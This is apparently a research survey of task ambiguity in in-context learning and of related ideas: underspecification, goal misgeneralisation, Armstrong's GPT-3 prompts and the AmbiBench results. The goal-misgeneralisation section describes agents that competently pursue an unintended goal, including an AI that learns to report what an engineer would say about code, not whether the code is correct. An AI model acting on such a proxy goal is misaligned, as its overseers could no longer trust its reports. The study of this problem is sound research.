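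There is a limit to how often this can happen. If a fraction b of the collection breaks the pattern, the probability that n demonstrations follow it and the query then breaks it is b(1 − b)ⁿ. This probability is largest when b = 1/(n + 1), where it is about 8% for four demonstrations and about 2% for sixteen. A shift removes the limit, because if the demonstrations come from a collection of black cats and white dogs and the queries come from somewhere else, every query can be a white cat. Ambiguity can therefore cause mistakes without a shift, but a shift can make them far more common.

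The limit also assumes a single rival rule, but a real picture has many features besides colour, such as the background, the lighting and the animal's pose. Suppose ten of them each independently match the label 70% of the time. The probability that at least one matches it in all four demonstrations is 1 − (1 − 0.7⁴)¹⁰, or about 94%. Short prompts are nearly always ambiguous in this sense, even when they come from a varied source.

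The drawing of a black cat is a shift without a disagreement, because the animal rule and the colour rule both label it "cat". If the classifier gets it wrong, it probably cannot recognise a cat in pencil strokes, and settling which rule the user meant would not help. Whether the rules agree does depend on which ones are considered. A rule based on the picture's average brightness could also fit the photographs, and it might label the drawing "dog" because most of the paper is white. As with "grue", one can always invent a rule that disagrees, so the table's columns make sense only for a list of rules that someone takes seriously.

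Armstrong and colleagues write that model splintering between the training and test environments results in a distribution shift. If splintering means that rules that fit the same training examples disagree on a new case, the white cat from the mixed collection is a counterexample. Their claim is more likely to hold for systems with very large training sets, because a rival rule that fits millions of examples probably has few exceptions in the distribution those examples came from.

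### Remedies for shift and remedies for ambiguity

A standard correction for covariate shift gives each training example the weight p_test(x) / p_train(x), so that inputs more common in use than in training count for more. This works if a new shelter has more long-haired black cats than the training set did. But the training set has no white cats, so p_train(x) is zero for a white cat and there is no example to reweight. Reweighting the black cats and white dogs doesn't help choose between the two rules, because both rules fit every example whatever its weight.

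More demonstrations from the same source will end the ambiguity only if the source contains cases that break the pattern. In the collection where 30% of animals break it, there is only a 0.3% chance that sixteen demonstrations all follow it. If 1% of animals break it, the chance is 85%. Si and colleagues got their film and restaurant prompts by selecting reviews that fit both rules. If half of all reviews were positive restaurant reviews or negative film reviews, sixteen chosen at random would all follow the pattern about once in 65,000 tries.

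Detecting a distribution shift does not resolve the ambiguity between the two rules. An out-of-distribution detector typically scores how well each input matches the training data and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. It may flag the drawing of a black cat, even though the two rules agree on it. A perfect detector should not flag the white cat from the mixed collection, because that cat comes from the same distribution as the demonstrations. If a detector does flag a white cat, the alarm is the same whether the user sorts by animal or by colour. The alarm can prompt the system to stop or ask, which may be enough to prevent harm, but it does not show which rule the user meant.

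Holtman warned Armstrong about a related limit. Uncertainty measures suppress many kinds of failure well, he said, but nobody should expect them to catch every bad situation in advance. Armstrong replied that he wanted to automate the whole process of navigating such situations, and that detection was one part of this process and a matter of degree. An alarm for ambiguity would compare the answers of rival rules with each other, instead of comparing the new input with old ones. Some later concept extrapolation algorithms do this with unlabelled data.

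### Underspecified training pipelines

In the year of Armstrong's post, a large team based mostly at Google described a closely related problem in ordinary machine learning. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions. If P is the training distribution and ℓ measures the cost of a wrong prediction, the risk of a predictor f is

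R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

F\* is the set of predictors with nearly the lowest risk. A pipeline that selects predictors only by risk returns an arbitrary member of F\*, even if one member has learned the right structure.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with what they call structural failure, in which the wrong rule is more accurate on the training data than the right one. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information that is not in the picture, so the most accurate predictor on the training distribution has to use them. The marks would be missing in deployment, because the classifier is meant to help make that judgement. With black cats and white dogs, by contrast, sorting by animal is as accurate in training as sorting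 by colour, because the data contain no white cats or black dogs.

The experiments rest on a simple prediction. If a structural conflict is to blame, two identically trained predictors should show the same defects in deployment. If the pipeline is underspecified, they may behave quite differently. D'Amour and colleagues therefore kept the data and the model specification fixed and changed only arbitrary choices that don't affect held-out performance, such as the random seed, the number that fixes the network's random starting weights and the order of its training data. They then gave the resulting predictors stress tests, which probe how a model behaves in ways that ordinary held-out data do not. The tests were of three kinds:

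- Stratified tests compare performance across subgroups, for example cats of different colours.
- Shifted tests measure average performance on a new distribution, such as drawings.
- Contrastive tests change one thing about an input and check whether the output changes as it should. Recolouring the cat in a photograph would be one.

The paper gives three examples with simple models, one simulated, one theoretical and one from medical genomics. Four larger case studies cover production-grade deep learning in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. The team found evidence of underspecification in every application. Predictors that performed equally well on held-out data performed differently on the stress tests. The differences affected robustness, fairness and whether predictions rested on real causes.

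Variation between seeds is good evidence of underspecification, but a lack of variation is only weak evidence against it. Colour is much easier to learn than the difference between a cat and a dog, so fifty networks trained on Holtman's pictures might all classify by colour. They would then all mislabel white cats as dogs, which would look like a structural failure even though classifying by species would have fit the training pictures equally well. Similarly, a language model might label the positive restaurant review as 1 for every ordering of the demonstrations because it is strongly biased towards sentiment, even if the prompt is ambiguous.

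Underspecification is also narrower than ambiguity in a prompt, because it concerns performance on a whole distribution. On the collection where 30% of animals break the pattern, sorting by colour is right 70% of the time and sorting by animal is always right. Held-out data would reveal this difference, so a pipeline with enough data from that collection is not underspecified between the two rules. Four demonstrations can still fit both rules, and a user with only four labelled pictures has no held-out set.

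The paper's term, "underspecification", caught on. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, in *Predicting is not Understanding*, used it for models that are equally accurate on their own domain but differ in other desirable properties, and set out to recognise and address such cases. Other researchers began deliberately training sets of models to rely on different features, and then choosing among them. The idea overlapped closely with Armstrong's work on splintering, and Anthis, in *All of Jacy Reese Anthis's Comments + Replies*, asked what exactly made splintering different from underspecification, and whether it was just the alignment context.

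D'Amour and colleagues look for the predictor with the right structure among several equally accurate ones, whereas Armstrong's account also covers cases where nobody has yet decided what the right structure is. This difference matters little for the white cat but more for concepts like honour, because a stress test needs an explicit statement of how the predictor should behave. Someone who wants pictures sorted by animal can write such a statement, but Homer could not have written one for honour in the modern world.

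### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent that acts on a mistaken rule can do more damage than a classifier, and researchers have a separate name for that case. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that only matched the intended one in training. Armstrong and colleagues define it with an intended reward R, another reward R′, training environments E and test environments E′. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and π^R is a policy that earns as much R as possible. The agent's policy π misgeneralises if

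- in E, π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R
- in E′, π ≈ π^R′ but π^R′ ≉ π^R.

In training, the agent behaves as if it maximises both R and R′. In the new environments, it still behaves as if it maximises R′, but this no longer earns much R. This differs from ordinary failure under distribution shift because the agent remains competent. For example, a robot that skilfully gathers up every black animal in the house, including the dogs, has the wrong goal, whereas failing to recognise a drawing of a cat would show a gap in its abilities.

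Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a more general account. They want to train an AI to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers cannot observe. They write M\* for the true causal structure of the environment, S for the set of distributions available in training and U for the training objective. A training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between U and another objective Ũ if

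for every σ in S, U and Ũ have the same set of optimal policies.

Ũ diverges substantially from U if there is some distribution, in training or outside it, on which every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very bad by the standard of U. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable on a set of distributions if it produces an optimal policy for each of them. Their lemma then states that if

1. the training method may output any agent that is robustly capable on S with respect to U, and
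2. the environment is ambiguous on S between U and a substantially divergent Ũ,

the method may output an agent that misgeneralises, pursuing Ũ on new distributions.

To prove this, suppose an agent is optimal for Ũ on every possible distribution. It is also optimal for U on the training distributions, because U and Ũ have the same optimal policies there, so by the first assumption training may produce it. The distribution on which Ũ leads to very bad results for U cannot be in S, because the optimal policies coincide on S, so it is a new distribution on which the agent is fully competent but has the wrong goal.

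Holtman's pictures satisfy the definition if S contains only black cats and white dogs, U rewards sorting by animal, and Ũ rewards sorting by colour. Adding the mixed collection to S would end the ambiguity, because sorting by colour would no longer be optimal for U. Like underspecification, ambiguity in this sense is a property of whole distributions, not of the few examples in a prompt.

The lemma's conclusion depends mostly on its first assumption, that the training method may output any agent that is optimal in training. Such a method has, by definition, no way to exclude the bad ones. Real methods are more likely to produce some of these agents than others, which may favour the intended goal or count against it, and the lemma gives no probability for either. The lemma also assumes exact ambiguity, with identical sets of optimal policies on every training distribution, and sets no threshold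 for "very bad". An agent in this framework is a map from distributions to policies, so its behaviour on a new distribution need not resemble its behaviour on an old one. The lemma is best read as showing that feedback on S alone cannot rule out Ũ, just as demonstrations alone cannot decide between rules that are consistent with them.

Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to an AI that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every training label is right, "predict whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer would say" are both optimal, though they give different answers on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. Another of their theorems covers an engineer who makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict. The training objective then rewards reproducing those mistakes, and every robustly capable agent will do so. This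 stronger result needs extra conditions, including that the AI's answer affects nothing in the environment except its own score. The two cases parallel D'Amour and colleagues' distinction between underspecification, which remains here even with perfect labels, and structural conflict, which arises when the engineer's mistakes are predictable. More labels from the same engineer would only reinforce that conflict.

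Both definitions of goal misgeneralisation require a new environment or distribution, but a language model can follow the wrong rule without either. With four pictures from the mixed collection in its prompt, it can competently sort the next animal by colour when the user meant species, even if that animal comes from the same collection.

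## The dead office worker and the reversed sentence: Armstrong's prompts for GPT-3

Concept extrapolation means safely extending a concept to a more general setting. By April 2022 Armstrong had tried two short prompts on GPT-3 that bear on what this would mean for a language model. They are single prompts on old models, so they matter mainly as history. The prompt about a dead office worker fits several rules, which would continue the text in different ways. The prompt with a reversed sentence shows a failure that looks similar but probably has a different cause.

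### Going to work on Saturday

The dead worker appears in Armstrong's post *More GPT-3 and symbol grounding*, which grew out of work with Rebecca Gorman and Oliver Daniel-Koch. Symbol grounding, as he used the term, is a correlation between symbols, such as the words of a text, and features of the world. He wanted to know whether GPT-3 continued a text from its wording alone or also from the things the words describe. He had already suggested a test using a diary whose latest entry ends with the writer promising to leave on a two-day holiday, without the diary, if tomorrow is sunny. The next day's entry is a discriminating query because a program that only imitates diary entries would produce another one, while a program that predicts the weather and works out the consequences would leave the page blank if it expected sun.

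The office worker is a simpler test of the same kind. The prompt has six lines, each beginning "She died on Friday the 5th." The first five lines each add that she went to work at the office on one day, from Monday the 1st to Friday the 5th. The sixth stops after "On Saturday the 6th,". The GPT-3 model text-davinci-001 continued with "she went to work at the office", giving those words a probability of over 99.7%. Sometimes it added that she went to work on Sunday as well. Yet when Armstrong asked it directly whether people who die can go to work at the office, it answered that there was no evidence that they do.

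He then deleted every mention of her death except the one in the first line, and the completions split.

| Continuation for Saturday | Probability | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| She went to work at the office | about 43% | repetition |
| She was found dead | about 34% | death |
| She died | about 11% | death, on the wrong day |
| She stayed home, stayed in bed or did not go to work | about 11% | weekend |

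Armstrong described three competing patterns for completing the text: repeating the sentence, taking the office worker's death into account, and treating Saturday as a day off. The two death-related completions add up to about 45%, slightly more than repetition.

All three patterns fit the five complete lines, because Monday to Friday are working days and she is alive for at least part of each. The lines act as demonstrations, but nobody stated a task or marked the date as the input and her activity as the answer, so the layout of the text was the only guide to what should change from line to line and what should stay the same. Saturday is the first date on which repetition gives a different completion from the other two patterns. It doesn't separate the death and weekend patterns well, though, because both keep her away from the office. Armstrong counted "she did not go to work" as a weekend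 completion, but it would be equally true if she were dead. Monday the 8th would have separated those two patterns better, because she would return to work under the weekend pattern.

Repeating the sentence about the woman's death made GPT-3 much more likely to say that she went to work. When the prompt mentioned her death once, the odds of "she went to work at the office" against everything else were about 0.75 to 1. When it mentioned her death six times, they were more than 330 to 1, over 400 times higher. The repetition is strong evidence about how the text will continue, because a writer who has repeated two sentences five times, changing only the date, will probably do it again. It adds no information about the woman, so someone who took the lines as a list of facts would have no reason to change their answer. The increase in the odds is what one would expect if a model infers the kind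 of document in the prompt, as Xie and colleagues proposed.

Armstrong could also strengthen the other patterns. Adding "It's the weekend!" before the last line made "she stayed home" more likely, and moving the death sentence from the first line to the last made all the death-related completions more likely. He gave no figures for either change. The second change is more revealing, because she dies on the same Friday wherever the sentence appears. A model that used the sentence purely as a fact would give the same answer either way. But a human writer who mentions a death just before describing Saturday probably means it to affect Saturday, so the sentence's position may be real evidence about how the text continues.

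The weekend pattern must have come from training, since the original prompt doesn't mention days off. Armstrong pointed to all the weekend holidays in GPT-3's training text. This fits well with the general view of Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), who argue in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* that language models solve tasks by extrapolating from priors in their training data, in a direction set by the context. Theirs is a position paper, and it leaves open whether the extrapolation preserves the meaning the user cared about.

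### A joke, a poem or a mistake

One reader of the post replied that GPT-3 only predicts how a text like this would continue. Ordinary stories don't repeat themselves like this, so the reader would have taken the prompt for a poem, a metaphor or a joke, and given the woman perhaps a 30 to 50% chance of going to work on Saturday. The version that mentions her death once looks more like a normal story, which would explain why the model's completions made more sense. The reader called this explanation "a shaky just-so story" and doubted that unusual prompts could show much either way. The reader thought a better test would use prompts that closely resemble the training data but depend on common knowledge or logical reasoning.

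The objection explains why the repeated version favoured "she went to work", though the reader's estimate is far below the model's 99.7%. Nobody collected real texts with this structure to see how they continue, so the model's figure could be closer to the truth than the reader's.

Another reader asked whether the model understood the prompt even when it produced "she was found dead", and proposed changing the first line to "She died on Sunday the 7th". She would then still be alive on Saturday, so "found dead" should become much less likely. If it did not, the model was probably responding to the word "died" without using the date. Nobody reported trying this. In 11% of the completions for the original prompt, she dies on Saturday even though she died on Friday in the first line, which gives some reason to suspect that the date had little influence.

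Armstrong had met a similar objection earlier. He had given GPT-3 a numbered list of instructions for anyone completing the text, which included avoiding list format, writing numbers as words and making every sentence at least 20 words long. The prompt broke off partway through item 11. GPT-3 finished the sentence and continued the list, using short sentences and numerals. Armstrong concluded that GPT-3 had interpreted the instructions as text, rather than as instructions about text.

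A commenter compared GPT-3 to someone who watches a typist through one-way glass, must predict every keystroke, and gets an electric shock for each mistake. After item 11, the safest prediction is item 12. Another commenter noted that items 6 to 11 already disobeyed the first five, so by Armstrong's standard the list was a bad completion of its own beginning. These are good objections, because continuing the list and obeying it were both reasonable ways to extend the prompt, and the text so far favoured continuing it.

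### The rain in Spain, backwards

Armstrong came up with the second prompt after someone at a conference in London challenged him to say what concept extrapolation would mean for GPT-3. He thought first of the office worker prompt, whose three patterns felt to him somewhat like possible extrapolations of the initial data. But concept extrapolation was supposed to involve a change in an algorithm's model of the world, with its goal then extended to the new situation. He thought of GPT-3's world as letters and words, and its goal as completing sentences in a coherent, humanlike way, so he looked for a prompt that would expand that world only slightly.

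On 20 April 2022 Armstrong published the result. The prompt was "ehT niar ni niapS syats ylniam ni eht", which is "The rain in Spain stays mainly in the" with each word spelt backwards. The correct next word is "nialp". A newer version of GPT-3, text-davinci-002, continued with "teg dluoc I 'segaJ niar ni dna ro niar ni eht segauq" and then repeated much the same words until it reached the length limit. With each word reversed, this begins "get could I Jages' rain in and or rain in the quages". Armstrong judged that the algorithm had reproduced the backward spelling but stopped putting the words in a sensible order, and so had failed to extend its objective to the new situation.

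This is weaker evidence than the office worker's percentages, because it is a single completion, generated with a setting that makes word choice partly random. GPT-3 could at least recall the line. When one commenter asked what it did with the line spelt normally, another reported that it supplied "plain".

Several commenters thought the problem was how GPT-3 receives text. It processes tokens, which are chunks of text often as long as a word, and reversing a word's letters produces completely different tokens. Backward spelling is therefore a much bigger change for GPT-3 than for someone who sees letters, so the prompt was much further from the text GPT-3 usually sees than Armstrong intended. One commenter had trained GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model, on many strings of letters followed by the same letters in reverse. The model didn't learn the pattern even after long training, but it learned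 to reverse the letters right away when the commenter put a number beside each one.

Other commenters worked around the problem with intermediate steps. One prompt showed how to reverse the word "alphabet" by separating its letters, numbering them, reversing their order and joining them again. With this example, GPT-3 produced correct reversals. A commenter then tried the approach on the rain in Spain, with instructions to reverse the words, complete the sentence and reverse the words of the result. GPT-3 first added a stray phrase, but then read the backward words correctly and completed the sentence as "The rain in Spain falls mainly on the plain", a common variant of the line. It failed to reverse the words of that sentence, writing "The main plain falls rain in Spain on the."

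One commenter argued that a person who had to type each token within about a second, with no chance to think, would do no better than GPT-3. Another replied that people can choose to think longer about a hard problem and GPT-3 could not, and that testers should record this limitation instead of excusing it. Both points are fair, but they concern GPT-3's ability to work out the answer, while Armstrong's diagnosis was about its objective.

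GPT-3 did fail on this prompt, although a commenter questioned this because it was still producing text. Almost anyone who typed this line backwards would have ended it with "nialp", and a good predictor would have made that word likely. But the objective of predicting the next token applies to backward text exactly as it does to ordinary text, so it does not need extending. (OpenAI had also trained these versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions, so prediction was not their only objective.) If the goal was to write coherent, humanlike sentences, as Armstrong supposed, how to extend it to this prompt is equally clear. The objective therefore does not splinter in the way that "rube" and "honour" did, where an old concept has several reasonable successors.

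### Failing at a rule and following another

The formula that averages over rules helps separate the two kinds of failure. The term p(h | D) is the weight each rule gets, and p(y | x, h) describes the answers each rule gives. A model that follows another rule has given more weight to that rule than to the one the user intended. A model that can't carry out a rule may give the intended rule the most weight and still get the answer wrong, for example because the rule takes many steps. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a chain of ten steps succeeds only about 35% of the time.

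*More GPT-3 and symbol grounding* describes a task that GPT-3 fairly clearly could not do. Armstrong told GPT-3 that it was in the middle of a three-by-three grid, facing north, with treasure behind it and to its left. It could move with the commands N, S, E and W. The answer is one step south and one step west, in either order. GPT-3 answered with all four letters, then rearranged them three times as Armstrong told it each answer was wrong. When he added that only two commands were needed, it answered "N, S", and its last attempt was "N, E, W". The task was explicit, and the corrections left no other plausible reading of it.

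| Prompt | Did the output fit a plausible rule? | What happened with a clearer or easier version? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker | Yes, repetition | Asked directly, the model found no evidence that dead people go to work | Another rule |
| List of instructions | Yes, continuing the list | A commenter suggested a clearer version, but nobody reported running it | Another rule |
| Reversed sentence | Only in part, the backward spelling | The model recovered the sentence but could not reverse it | Inability |
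| Treasure on the grid | No | Five corrections did not help | Inability |

The office worker is the least certain entry in the last column. Knowing that dead people don't go to work is easier than comparing two dates and applying that knowledge to Saturday. If GPT-3 could not reliably make that comparison and apply the knowledge, it may have continued the repetition partly because that was the one pattern it could carry out well. Armstrong could have tested this by asking directly whether a woman who died on Friday the 5th went to work on Saturday the 6th, but the question he asked left out the dates.

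What a user should do next depends on whether the model favored a different rule or couldn't carry out the intended one. A plain instruction, or an example that fits only one of the rules, can make a model favor that rule, but GPT-3 needed separated letters and intermediate steps to spell a word backwards. Measuring a model's preference between rules therefore requires rules that it can carry out equally well. Controlled experiments can meet this requirement, but Armstrong's prompts did not.

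There seem to be no published runs of either prompt, or of a close variant, on a model from 2025 or 2026. Many current models can write out intermediate steps before answering, which removes one of the excuses commenters made for GPT-3, but that doesn't show how they would continue the office worker's week. A new test would also need new wording, because the posts have been public since 2022 and a recent model's training data may include the answer "nialp".

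## AmbiBench: can more examples or an instruction settle the task?

Armstrong's prompts left it unclear whether GPT-3 had chosen another rule or could not carry out the intended one. AmbiBench, introduced in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, December 2022), reduces this problem by using very easy rules. A person or a language model labels short sentences X or Y. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor place, and either feature could decide the label. The benchmark has six tasks, one for each feature, grouped in three pairs.

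| Pair of features | Example sentence |
|---|---|
| Person or animal; indoor or outdoor place | The researcher is in the museum |
| Religious or secular leader; "he" or "she" | He is in the museum with the rabbi |
| Proper or common noun; negated or not | Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio |

An ambiguous task is different from an ambiguous input. In "The nurse handed the doctor her phone", the task is clearly to say who "her" refers to, but the sentence doesn't contain enough information to tell. More demonstrations of resolving pronouns would not reveal whose phone it was. In AmbiBench, the inputs are clear, since a duck is an animal and a canyon is outdoors. The task is unclear, but one more labelled sentence may settle it.

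One of the benchmark's prompts begins with an instruction to output X if the sentence contains a certain category, with "category withheld" in place of the category's name. Four rules are possible at the start, because either feature could determine the output and either of its values could go with X.

| Demonstration | Label | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | X for people, X for animals, X for indoor places, X for outdoor places |
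| The photographer is in the restaurant | Y | X for animals, X for outdoor places |
| The mountain lion is in the river | X | X for animals, X for outdoor places |
| The hiker is in the cave | X | X for outdoor places |

The mountain lion adds nothing, because both remaining rules already gave it an X. The hiker settles the task by being a person outdoors.

### Two examples and an instruction

The first experiment tested whether an instruction can settle a task that the examples leave open. Each prompt had two demonstrations, one with each label, and both features changed between them. For example, a hawk in a canyon is X and a director in a museum is Y. The query combined the features differently, as in a hiker in a meadow, so the two possible rules always gave different labels. An informative instruction named the feature that determined the label, and an uninformative one did not. Each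 model received 720 prompts with each kind of instruction, and Tamkin and colleagues randomised the order, the format and the meaning of the letters.

With the uninformative instruction, people and many of the models scored about 50%. Several models without human feedback training scored lower because they often produced some other letter, such as Z. With the informative instruction, people scored perfectly on all but one task, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 came close. The other models did relatively poorly, including the 175-billion-parameter davinci, which had no human feedback training, and smaller models that did. Scale and human feedback training seemed to help only in combination.

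An average of 50% here can come from guessing or from always following the same feature of a pair, which would score 100% on one task and 0% on the other. Such a preference probably explains why people scored 100% on negation even when the instruction withheld the category. The demonstrations fit both negation and proper nouns, so nothing in the prompt could have told people which one mattered. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people have an inductive bias that makes negation stand out. That seems plausible, because "not" reverses the claim a sentence makes, while replacing "the director" with "Paul Atreides" only changes whom it is about. The same bias should produce scores near zero when the proper noun decides the label.

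The human sample was small. Each person saw only one prompt, and apparently 51 people took the version with the uninformative instruction, which leaves eight or nine for negation. If eight people guessed at random, the chance of all being right would be 1 in 256, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But we can't tell from so few people how strong or common the bias is.

### Twenty examples, and the meaning of chance

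The second experiment withheld the category throughout and supplied more examples instead. The 96 human participants saw twenty sentences one at a time, typed a label for each and then saw the correct label. The models received the same kind of sequence, and Tamkin and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the correct label at every step. Each model again received 720 prompts.

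For comparison, they used a Bayesian oracle, which "performs perfectly" once the examples have settled the task and performs at chance before then. According to the appendix, both features of every sentence in this experiment were random and independent, and each value had a probability of one half. So only about half the queries were discriminating, unlike in the first experiment.

This changes what a learner can achieve before it knows the task. After one demonstration, one rule remains for each feature. On half of the possible queries the two rules agree, so the learner can be certain of the label, and on the other half it has to guess. Its expected accuracy is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%. Each later demonstration has a 50% chance of separating the rules. An exact Bayesian learner that starts with no preference between the features reaches an accuracy of

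1 − (½)ⁿ⁺¹

after n demonstrations. The oracle as Tamkin and colleagues describe it reaches only 1 − (½)ⁿ from the first demonstration on, because it guesses even when both rules give the same label.

| Demonstrations | Probability that the task is still open | Exact Bayesian learner | Oracle as described |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 88% | 75% |
| 3 | 25% | 94% | 88% |
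| 4 | 12.5% | 97% | 94% |

The oracle is always one example behind the best possible learner. All the models did considerably worse than the oracle, so if Tamkin and colleagues calculated the oracle as they describe, the models were even further behind the best possible learner in the first few examples.

A model that confidently follows the wrong feature scores 0% in the first experiment, where every query is discriminating. In the second, it scores about 50% because the wrong feature gives the right label half the time, so its accuracy doesn't distinguish it from a model that guesses.

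The best model, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the human participants. The participants did about as well as Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a 178-billion-parameter model from AI21, and the much smaller curie. Surprisingly, curie also beat davinci. Training on human feedback hurt performance at curie's size but greatly improved it at davinci's. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the result superhuman, since the participants were one sample of online workers and may have become tired or distracted over twenty sentences.

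The paper's appendix has a more practical example, in which text-davinci-002 writes commands that create storage buckets on Amazon's cloud service. Both demonstrations are for people with Japanese names and put the bucket in a Japanese region. The next request is for Margaret Richards. The model could keep the same region for everyone or choose one to suit the name, and it did each some of the time. It chose a different region far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one demonstration that paired a name of a given origin with the Japanese region made the model nearly perfect on other names of that origin. A single well-chosen example was enough here, but someone first had to notice the problem, which could be hard in a long command with many settings.

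### Training on ambiguous examples

The success of text-davinci-002 was puzzling because OpenAI had described training it to follow instructions, not to work out unclear ones from examples. But OpenAI had also reported that some of its human feedback data combined instructions with few-shot examples. If some of those instructions were vague, the model may have learned to rely on the examples.

To test this idea, Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned plain davinci on 272 ambiguous AmbiBench prompts, 68 from each of four tasks, with between 4 and 20 examples per prompt. They then tested it on the remaining pair of tasks, and repeated the procedure so that each pair was left out once. The fine-tuned models caught up with text-davinci-002 on all three pairs and appeared to beat it over the first eight examples.

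A control version of davinci had the same kind of training, except that only one feature varied within each prompt. For instance, the sentences might mention both people and animals, but always indoors. This version did not improve at all, so familiarity with the sentence types and labels, which were the same in both kinds of training, cannot explain the gain. A model can succeed on the control prompts by tracking whichever feature changes. When two features change and only one matters, it has to compare the examples to identify which one. The control is good evidence that training on prompts with two varying features taught the model to make this comparison.

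This result doesn't establish a general skill with ambiguity. The unseen tasks also had exactly two changing features, one of which decided the label, and the models may have learned to expect this. Most of the training prompts also contained enough evidence to identify the task. When the features are independent, nine demonstrations leave the task ambiguous only about 0.4% of the time. The models therefore had little practice with prompts like the sixteen film and restaurant reviews, where all the examples fit more than one rule.

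The result is consistent with OpenAI's model having learned in a similar way, but doesn't show that it did, or that correct labels are the best training signal. On the flight task, Tsvilodub and colleagues found that a model trained on users' true choices encoded more information about their preferences than it used in its recommendations. When they replaced its internal beliefs with those of a second model, trained on a Bayesian assistant's answers, its recommendations became more accurate by the Bayesian standard but were still less accurate than the second model's. AmbiBench's fine-tuning used only the true labels, so training on the oracle's uncertainty might have worked better.

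### Describing the rule in words

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether models could name the rule they were following. At the end of the twenty-example prompts, they asked text-davinci-002 what the withheld category was. They asked the newer text-davinci-003 for its best guess, because it often replied to the first wording that it needed more context. They then sorted the answers by hand. Although the models labelled the sentences well, they struggled to name the category in four of the six tasks. In the other two, religious leaders and proper nouns, they sometimes named it correctly. Some wrong answers gave a different category, such as "animals" when the rule concerned outdoor places, and others said only that the category was withheld.

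The sample was only 10 or 20 answers per task. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) used a larger dataset, ArticulateRules, in which models classify text by a rule and then either state the rule in their own words or pick it from a list. A fine-tuned GPT-3 was poor at stating its rules. The paper suggests that fine-tuning may have attached a classifier to the model's final activations, which the model would have no way to describe, but it didn't test this. That explanation would not apply to AmbiBench, where the models learned the rule in context.

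### When more examples help

AmbiBench's sentences come from templates, its tasks have only two candidate features, and the models tested on it date from 2020 to 2022. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks may have arbitrarily many rival interpretations. There seem to be no published AmbiBench scores for models from 2025 or 2026, but later studies have tested parts of the same question with other tasks.

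*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares ambiguous examples with identifying ones, which fit fewer rules. One task is to match countries to sports, and the other is to match companies to people, such as their founders. With two, four or eight examples, identifying ones consistently gave higher accuracy, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples, as Bayes' rule would predict.

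*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports a starker result. A model sees that [2, 5] gives 2 and [4, 3] gives 4, which fits both "choose the even number" and "choose the first number". Its accuracy at choosing the even number was 0%. Changing the second list to [3, 4], with the answer still 4, rules out the first-number rule. Accuracy was then 94%, so the model could clearly apply the even-number rule. The 0% is a failure only if the even number was the right choice, which the ambiguous examples did not establish. Measurements inside the network suggest that the model was following the first-number rule in that case.

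Adding text to a prompt does reduce ambiguity on average, under certain assumptions. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that

E[A(x₁ ∘ x₂)] ≤ A(x₁),

where A measures task ambiguity, x₁ is the original prompt, and x₂ is further text drawn from the probability distribution that x₁ implies. The inequality allows the reduction to be zero, as it is when every new example fits both rules. A single addition can also make matters worse. In the film-review calculation, for instance, a model with a very strong prior for sentiment became less certain after an example that favoured topic. The paper guarantees a result at least as good as before only if the leading task stays the same and the new text is at least as probable under it as under any other task.

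Models may also use clear examples to interpret unclear ones. English verbs such as "put" have the same present and past forms, so "put → put" fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word". *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) includes such verbs in a set of deliberately ambiguous tasks, along with words like "menu" that are the same in English and French. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) used such verbs to study the connections inside Google's small Gemma-2 2B model. A stripped-down version that processed each example separately and then combined the results scored 93% on ordinary past tenses. It did worse when the prompt contained many ambiguous verbs, and mostly made copying errors. Connections between examples mattered more with these prompts, perhaps because they let an unclear example take information from a clear one.

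### What an instruction is worth

AmbiBench's informative instruction names the rule exactly. Without it, an exact Bayesian learner would need nine random examples to reach 99.9% accuracy, so the instruction is worth about nine examples. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) makes this kind of comparison precise by defining a description's value as the number of extra demonstrations that would reduce the error by the same amount.

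Their main setting is numerical. The task is to learn d unknown weights, and each demonstration gives d random numbers and their weighted sum, plus some noise. A description supplies a guess for every weight. Its precision c is 1/τ², where τ is the typical error of a guess. If the description is certain to concern the right task, predictions from it alone have an expected squared error of d/c. A learner that starts out knowing almost nothing about the weights, and has t demonstrations but no description, has an error of d/(t − d − 1). The two are equal when

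t = c + d + 1.

With five weights and a precision of 100, the description is worth about 106 demonstrations.

But suppose there is a 10% chance that the description belongs to some other task. Before any demonstrations, it is then worth only about 4.7 demonstrations, and making it more precise hardly helps, because nothing in the prompt shows whether it applies. After 100 demonstrations, it is worth 83.5 demonstrations, because the examples can now confirm or contradict it. Instructions and examples can therefore make each other more useful. Similarly, a description that covers three of the five weights is worth 3.2 demonstrations at the start and 44 after 100.

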